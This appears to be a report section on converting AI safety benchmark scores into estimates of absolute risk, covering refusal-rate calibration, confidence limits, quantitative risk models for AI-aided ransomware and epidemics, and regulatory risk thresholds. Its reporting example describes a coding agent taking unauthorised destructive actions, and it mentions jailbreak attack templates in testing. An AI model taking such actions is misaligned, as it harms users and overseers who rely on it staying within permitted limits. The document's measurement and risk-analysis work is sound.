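Errors build up when a developer replaces its test several times. With one shared model and 1,000 prompts per test, as in the example of X and Y, each conversion from one test to the next has a standard error of about 0.13 in log-odds. After four conversions the standard error is about 0.26, so the converted odds could easily be 1.65 times too high or too low. Using 25 shared models for each conversion would reduce the standard error to about a fifth, if the models' errors were independent. Running the original test again with saved models and prompts would avoid the conversions.

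## Turning scores into estimates and limits of absolute risk

A fixed scale makes this year's score comparable with last year's, but it doesn't show how much harm either score represents. To estimate risk (R) from a failure rate (p), an evaluator has to multiply the rate by exposure (N) and harm per failure (h), so that R = N × p × h, and check that the failure rate in the test resembles the one in real use. Deciding whether the estimated risk is acceptable also requires a limit.

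### From refusal rates to exposure

Yu and colleagues apply three tests from measurement science to safety scores. A score has proportionality if a change in the score means a proportional change in risk. It has invariance if it means the same thing in different settings. It has traceable calibration if somebody has linked it to a real quantity, as temperature scales are linked to the freezing point of water. Most benchmarks do badly on these tests. When a chatbot's toxicity score falls from 0.48 to 0.23, its users don't necessarily encounter half as much harm, because nobody has established how the scale relates to harm.

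To show what calibration could look like, the researchers took the refusal rates of Claude 3 Haiku, a 2024 model, from a benchmark called AIR 2024. They multiplied the share of requests that the model did not refuse by how common each kind of request is in WildChat, a collection of about a million real requests to chatbots:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests

| Category | Refusal rate | Share of real requests | Requests not refused, per million |
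|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | 11,500 |
| Violence and extremism | 84.8% | 0.79% | 1,200 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |

These figures follow the paper's appendix, because its main table swaps the refusal rates for the first two categories. The model refuses sexual and violent requests at similar rates, but about ten times as many sexual ones get through. Even if it refused exactly 90% of both, 5,930 sexual requests and 790 violent ones per million would get through. Raw refusal rates therefore fail the invariance test. The calibrated figures are proportional to the number of bad responses within a category, but not to harm, since one bad response about self-harm may do more damage than hundreds of sexual ones.

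This weighting preserves the ranking of models within each category but, contrary to what Yu and colleagues write, can change their overall ranking. Claude 3 Opus refused a larger share of requests overall than the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 (84.4% against 70.9%), but a smaller share of sexual ones (68.8% against 80.2%). Across the four weighted categories, Opus would let through about 20,000 requests per million and Llama about 13,700.

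The researchers warn that WildChat's users may not be typical. The calculation also assumes that a model refuses real requests as often as it refuses the benchmark's prompts, most of which a language model wrote. It is better to test each category thoroughly and apply the weights afterwards than to choose test prompts in proportion to real requests, which is one alternative the researchers suggest. A test of 10,000 prompts chosen that way would contain only about five on self-harm.

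In another example, Yu and colleagues estimate the legal liability of a platform that receives 3.65 million requests a year. They assume that 1% of requests are attempts to bypass a model's copyright safeguards. GPT-4 Turbo failed on 0.6% of such attempts in one benchmark, and about 0.2% of alleged infringements end in a lawsuit. With typical damages of $31,591, the expected liability is about $14,000 a year, which the researchers round to $10,000. However, their typical award is an average on a logarithmic scale, which gives little weight to very large awards. Expected loss should be calculated from the ordinary average. If awards follow a lognormal distribution with the spread they report, that average is about 13 times as high, and the expected liability is closer to $180,000.

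### What a perfect test result allows

A model that passes 3,000 independent tests without a failure could still have a true failure rate above zero. If p is the true rate, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^3,000, which equals 5% when p is about 0.1%, so 0.1% is the 95% upper limit. Dividing 3 by the number of tests gives a quick estimate of this limit. The last column of the table applies the limit to a service that receives a million risky requests a day.

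| Tests without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Failures a day that the result can't rule out |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

The formula requires independent tests, and often they aren't independent. For *Measuring What Matters*, Singapore's Government Technology Agency tested two chatbots on 1,600 basic prompts and on 33,600 variants, 21 for each basic prompt, made with attack templates. If a chatbot had passed all 33,600, the formula would give an upper limit of 0.009% on its failure rate. But a chatbot that handles one variant of a prompt well may handle the other 20 well for the same reason. If all 21 variants of a prompt always passed or failed together, there would be only 1,600 independent tests, and the limit would be 0.19%.

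The test prompts must also resemble real requests. Of the 210 benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 143 rely on single questions and answers, while a real user in distress may reveal the problem gradually over many messages. Attackers change their wording until something works, but most benchmarks use a fixed list of prompts. A single label can also cover very different requests. One set of prompts about "violent wrongdoing" included both operational planning and fictional role-play, so a test with the wrong mix of the two would give the wrong rate.

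Yu and colleagues suggest treating a benchmark's failure rate as a lower bound on real risk and adding a safety margin, as engineers design a bridge to carry more than its expected load. The margin is sensible, but the rate is a lower bound only if the test is easier than real use. A test full of jailbreak attempts may exaggerate how often ordinary users get a bad response. Grading a random sample of real traffic is a better check, though it comes too late to inform the decision to release.

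### How practitioners set pass marks

Companies that build applications on language models have to choose a pass mark without a general standard for "safe enough". *Measuring What Matters* advises them to use their first results as a baseline, decide how much risk they can tolerate in their own setting, and read the failures by hand. A maker of aircraft parts may care little about hateful language but a great deal about invented technical details, while the priorities for a companion chatbot are the reverse. The guide also warns against rejecting an application because of a poor score alone, since other measures, such as requiring users to log in, can make attacks less likely.

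This advice leaves the pass mark to judgement, but an organisation that can put a number on tolerable harm can calculate one. If L is the most harm it will accept in a period, the highest acceptable failure rate is

p = L / (N × h)

For example, a company might expect 10,000 risky requests a month and $50 of damage per failure, and accept up to $1,000 of damage a month. Its pass mark is then a failure rate of 0.2%, and the company needs 1,500 independent tests without a failure to be 95% confident of meeting it. If risky requests triple, the pass mark falls to 0.067% and the company needs 4,500 such tests, whereas a pass mark based on the first round of results would not change.

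### How a quantitative risk model works

Testing alone can't establish that a disaster is extremely rare. American aviation rules require that failures which would prevent an aircraft from flying and landing safely occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. To show this by flying, a manufacturer would need three billion hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years. Engineers in aerospace and nuclear power instead break a disaster into smaller events, estimate the probability of each, and combine them. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) does the same for cyberattacks in which criminals or governments use AI, following the six steps of a companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025). The numbers below come from its model of ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies,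 in which criminals steal and lock a company's data and demand payment.

1. Choose the scenarios. The researchers chose nine, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states.
2. Divide each scenario into factors: the number of attackers, attempts per attacker per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. They divided the chance of success further into stages, such as getting into the network and moving between its computers.
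3. Estimate the risk without AI. They estimated that about ten groups carry out this kind of attack, that each makes 200 attempts a year, and that roughly 10% succeed, which implies about 200 successful attacks a year.
4. Choose benchmark results as inputs. They used two sets of cybersecurity tasks, Cybench and BountyBench, and recorded the hardest task that an AI model could complete.
5. Ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had a model that could complete that task. Nine cybersecurity specialists gave a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence in that range. They then discussed their answers and revised them.
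6. Combine the estimates. A computer repeatedly draws a value for every factor from the experts' ranges and multiplies them, which produces a range of possible annual losses.

Dividing an attack into stages shows how modest help at each stage can compound. If an attack has five stages and AI raises the chance of success at each from 60% to 70%, the chance that the whole attack succeeds rises from 7.8% to 16.8%.

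Even the estimates without AI rely heavily on judgement. The researchers estimated the number of attempts per group at 150 a year from how much work a gang of ten could manage, 350 from records of past attacks, and 400 from how often a gang would need a payment to stay motivated. They settled on 200, with a plausible range of 75 to 500, and put the number of groups between 1 and 40. The number of successful attacks would be about eight a year with both factors at the bottom of their ranges and 2,000 with both at the top.

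In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI available in October 2025 increased expected losses. The decrease in the other two may be weak evidence about real attackers, because a language model supplied the estimates for every scenario except the one the specialists assessed. The model predicted that AI tools would hinder some skilled attackers, and it often gave narrower ranges than the originals, which removed some of the largest possible losses. Where both people and the model made estimates, the people predicted a much larger increase in risk, in some cases by more than a factor of ten. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers. They published the numbers so that other experts could identify which estimates they disagree with.

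In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a report on a workshop of 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) observe that most current risk models treat their inputs as independent, which is rarely justified. Suppose an attack has two stages, and the chance of success at each with AI is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. If the two uncertainties are independent, the attack has a 25% chance of succeeding. If an AI model that is good at one stage is always good at the other, the chance is 41%. Murray and colleagues reduce this problem by asking for the chance of success at each stage given success at the one before.

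### A forecast of epidemics

Researchers can also ask experts how a benchmark result would change the chance of a catastrophe. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled general forecasters. They asked for the chance that people would cause, deliberately or by accident, an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median specialist estimated 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. This raises expected deaths from at least 300 a year to at least 1,500.

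Most participants expected AI to reach this level after 2030. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, OpenAI's o3 model had already reached it by April 2025. That doesn't mean the risk is 1.5%, because the specialists may have assumed that other advances would accompany such a model. In a separate scenario in which AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the median estimate was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies added protection against jailbreaks and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders.

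Evaluators shouldn't read uplift as the increase in risk, because laboratory skill is only one of the things an attacker needs. A later study, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, reports that most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the chance of a large outbreak after seeing the results of a 2025 laboratory trial. The forecasters would expect the chance of an outbreak to double, not quintuple, if a future trial found that AI made people five times as successful.

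### Risk thresholds

An estimate affects a decision only if somebody has decided how much risk is too much. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines a risk threshold as a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. AI developers more often use capability thresholds, which require stronger safeguards once a model can do something dangerous, such as help a novice make a known weapon. Capabilities are easier to test than risk, but they are only a proxy for it, because risk also depends on how many people want to cause harm, whether they can use the model, and how well society is prepared.

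Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds and capability thresholds together. A company or regulator would first set an acceptable level of risk, then use a risk model to find the capability at which a system would exceed that level, and make that capability the threshold for stronger safeguards. Until risk estimates improve, the company would base its decisions mainly on capability thresholds. Setting the acceptable level in advance makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable, but it also gives the company a reason to produce low estimates.

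They would usually limit the increase in risk for dangers that existed before AI, such as cyberattacks. They want that limit set in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. However, they warn that if each company's baseline includes the models it expects from its rivals, each could behave recklessly because it assumes the others will.

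Since then, companies have widely adopted capability thresholds but mostly skipped the first step of setting an acceptable level of risk. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to define thresholds for intolerable risk but were free to define them by capability. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, February 2026) found that capability thresholds were still the usual practice and that companies often left out safety margins. Jackson and colleagues described the thresholds similarly in September.

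Laws and codes only partly quantify risk. California's SB 53 concerns risks that could plausibly contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage, according to Jackson and colleagues. This gives a figure for severity, but uses the word "plausibly" instead of a probability. The EU's Code of Practice requires a safety margin, but lets developers express a risk as a word such as "moderate" instead of a number.

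### Acceptance rules from other industries

Regulators outside AI use several rules to decide whether a risk is acceptable. One is the European transport rule GAMAB ("globalement au moins aussi bon"), under which a new system must be at least as safe as the existing state of the art. Ziosi and colleagues compare this rule with AI developers' use of marginal risk. A related principle allows one risk to rise if others fall by at least as much.

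Britain's nuclear regulator sets fixed limits on risk. According to Koessler and colleagues, a plant is unacceptable if it gives a member of the public more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of death a year, and broadly acceptable if that chance is below 1 in a million. Many industries combine such limits with the rule that risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Between the two limits, the operator must keep adding safeguards until the cost of another would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

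Suppose a transport service causes four injuries a year, and a company proposes running a second service alongside it that would also cause four a year.

| Rule | Decision on the second service | Total injuries a year |
|---|---|---|
| At least as good as the existing service (GAMAB) | Accept | 8 |
| At most five injuries per service | Accept | 8 |
| As low as reasonably practicable | Accept after adding a cheap safeguard that halves its injuries | 6 |
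| At most five injuries from all services together | Reject unless it causes one injury or fewer | 5 |

GAMAB works best when a new system replaces an old one. If regulators measured risk perfectly, each replacement would be at least as safe as the last, and any improvement would become the new minimum. But small increases in risk that tests miss can add up over a series of replacements, as they can for AI models. A fixed limit stops this drift at a known level, though it allows a very safe system to get worse until it reaches the limit. ALARP requires risk to fall as safeguards get cheaper, but it sets no maximum. If safeguards become more expensive, or a company persuades its regulator that delay is very costly, ALARP can permit more risk. A fixed limit on total risk, with ALARP applied below it, gives the best protection against drift.

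A limit on each person's risk is not enough, because it doesn't restrict how many people are exposed. A 1 in a million chance of death a year means one expected death a year among a million people and 1,000 among a billion. Many regulators therefore also limit the chance of accidents that kill many people at once. AI regulators can't simply copy those limits, because they vary enormously. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues cite limits from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year.

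### Sharing a cumulative limit

American rules for rocket launches once set a separate risk limit of 30 in a million for each of three hazards: debris, toxic gas and blast. They now set a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together. A launch with risks of 50, 5 and 5 in a million would have failed the old rule, even though its total of 60 was below the 90 that the three limits allowed together. The new limit still applies to each launch separately, so ten times as many launches can bring ten times the risk.

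A cumulative limit for AI would have to cover every model in use. Suppose governments accepted a 0.1% annual chance of an AI-caused catastrophe and divided it equally among five developers, giving each 0.02%. One developer already has two models in use, with risks of 0.008% and 0.007%, and wants to add a third at 0.008%. Its total would be 0.023%, so it would have to improve its safeguards or withdraw an older model. A developer that had published its models' weights could not withdraw those models, so their risk would count against its share indefinitely.

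Assigning the shares would be difficult. If a sixth developer joined and the regulator divided the total equally again, each share would fall to 0.0167%. A company at 0.018% would then exceed its limit without having changed anything. The regulator could avoid this by reserving some of the total for newcomers. Shares based on the number of users would favour the largest companies and make little sense for dangers that depend more on a model's capability than its popularity. An auction would let the richest companies buy the right to endanger people who receive none of the benefit.

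Some harms also have no single source. If an attacker needs two companies' models to build a weapon, removing either model would prevent the attack, so counting the full risk against both companies would count it twice. The regulator would need information that no single organisation has. Koessler and colleagues point out that companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments know more about potential attackers. They consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to set risk thresholds. A limit shared by companies in several countries would require an agreement between governments.

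### Are the estimates guesswork?

The most common objection to this approach is that nobody can calculate the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened. Koessler and colleagues accept much of this objection, acknowledging that there is little data on past incidents, that researchers understand AI systems poorly, and that there may be dangers nobody has thought of. Other critics, whom Yu and colleagues discuss, argue that AI failures come from interactions between people, organisations and software, so methods developed for failures of machine parts may not suit them. The tenfold disagreements in the ransomware model also support the objection.

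A relative rule still requires the guess, because a company that releases a model on the grounds that it is no riskier than its predecessor has assumed that the predecessor's risk was acceptable. Koessler and colleagues make the same point about releases in general. A company that releases a system might be accepting a 0.01% increase in the chance that somebody acquires a biological weapon, whether or not anyone has written the figure down. If the company publishes a number, other people can challenge it.

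Even a rough estimate can settle some decisions. Suppose experts can say only that a model's annual risk of catastrophe is between 0.01% and 1%. The model then exceeds a limit of 0.001% even on the most optimistic estimate, and is well within a limit of 5%. If the limit is inside the range, such as 0.1%, the estimate can't show whether the model meets it, and the company knows that it needs better evidence or stronger safeguards. A finding that the model is 20% safer than its predecessor would not show whether it meets any of these limits.

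None of this makes the estimates accurate enough to be the only basis for a decision. A regulator may trust "0.001%" more than "very low" even if both rest on the same guess. Koessler and colleagues therefore want risk estimates to inform decisions without determining them. They suggest involving outside assessors and asking different people to estimate different steps towards a disaster, which makes it harder for a company to get the total it wants. Yu and colleagues note that nuclear and aviation engineers also treat their risk estimates as approximate. These engineers use the estimates to compare orders of magnitude and find the largest sources of danger, then add safety margins.

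### A format for reporting results

Developers could make their results much more useful by publishing a few more numbers with each comparison. The table uses invented figures to show a possible report for the coding agent discussed earlier, whose failure rate halved while the monthly damage tripled.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Level | 20 unauthorised destructive actions in 10,000 test tasks, or 0.2% |
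| Difference | 0.2 percentage points lower than the baseline |
| Baseline and its date | Version 1, released in March 2026 and retested in November 2026 on the same edition of the test |
| Exposure | 300,000 tasks a month, up from 100,000 |
| Harm per failure | About $2,000, up from $1,000 |
| Uncertainty | Failure rate of 0.12% to 0.31% (95% interval); harm per failure of $500 to $8,000 (staff estimate) |
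| Expected harm | $1.2 million a month, up from $400,000 |

The estimate is about $180,000 a month with both uncertain figures at their lowest and about $7.4 million with both at their highest. The range for cost per failure is the less reliable of the two, so the developer would learn more by investigating what its past failures cost than by running more tests. Rare catastrophes need a separate estimate with its own probability and limit, because an average of $2,000 per failure could easily leave them out.

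Current benchmarks fall far short of this. When Yu and colleagues checked AIR 2024 against their own list of 37 good practices, it fully met seven. It had no confidence intervals, no weighting by real use and no safety margin. Some of the missing items, such as the number of failures and the date of the baseline, would be easy to add. Exposure is more sensitive because it reveals how much business a company does, but a company that won't publish it could still give it to a regulator.
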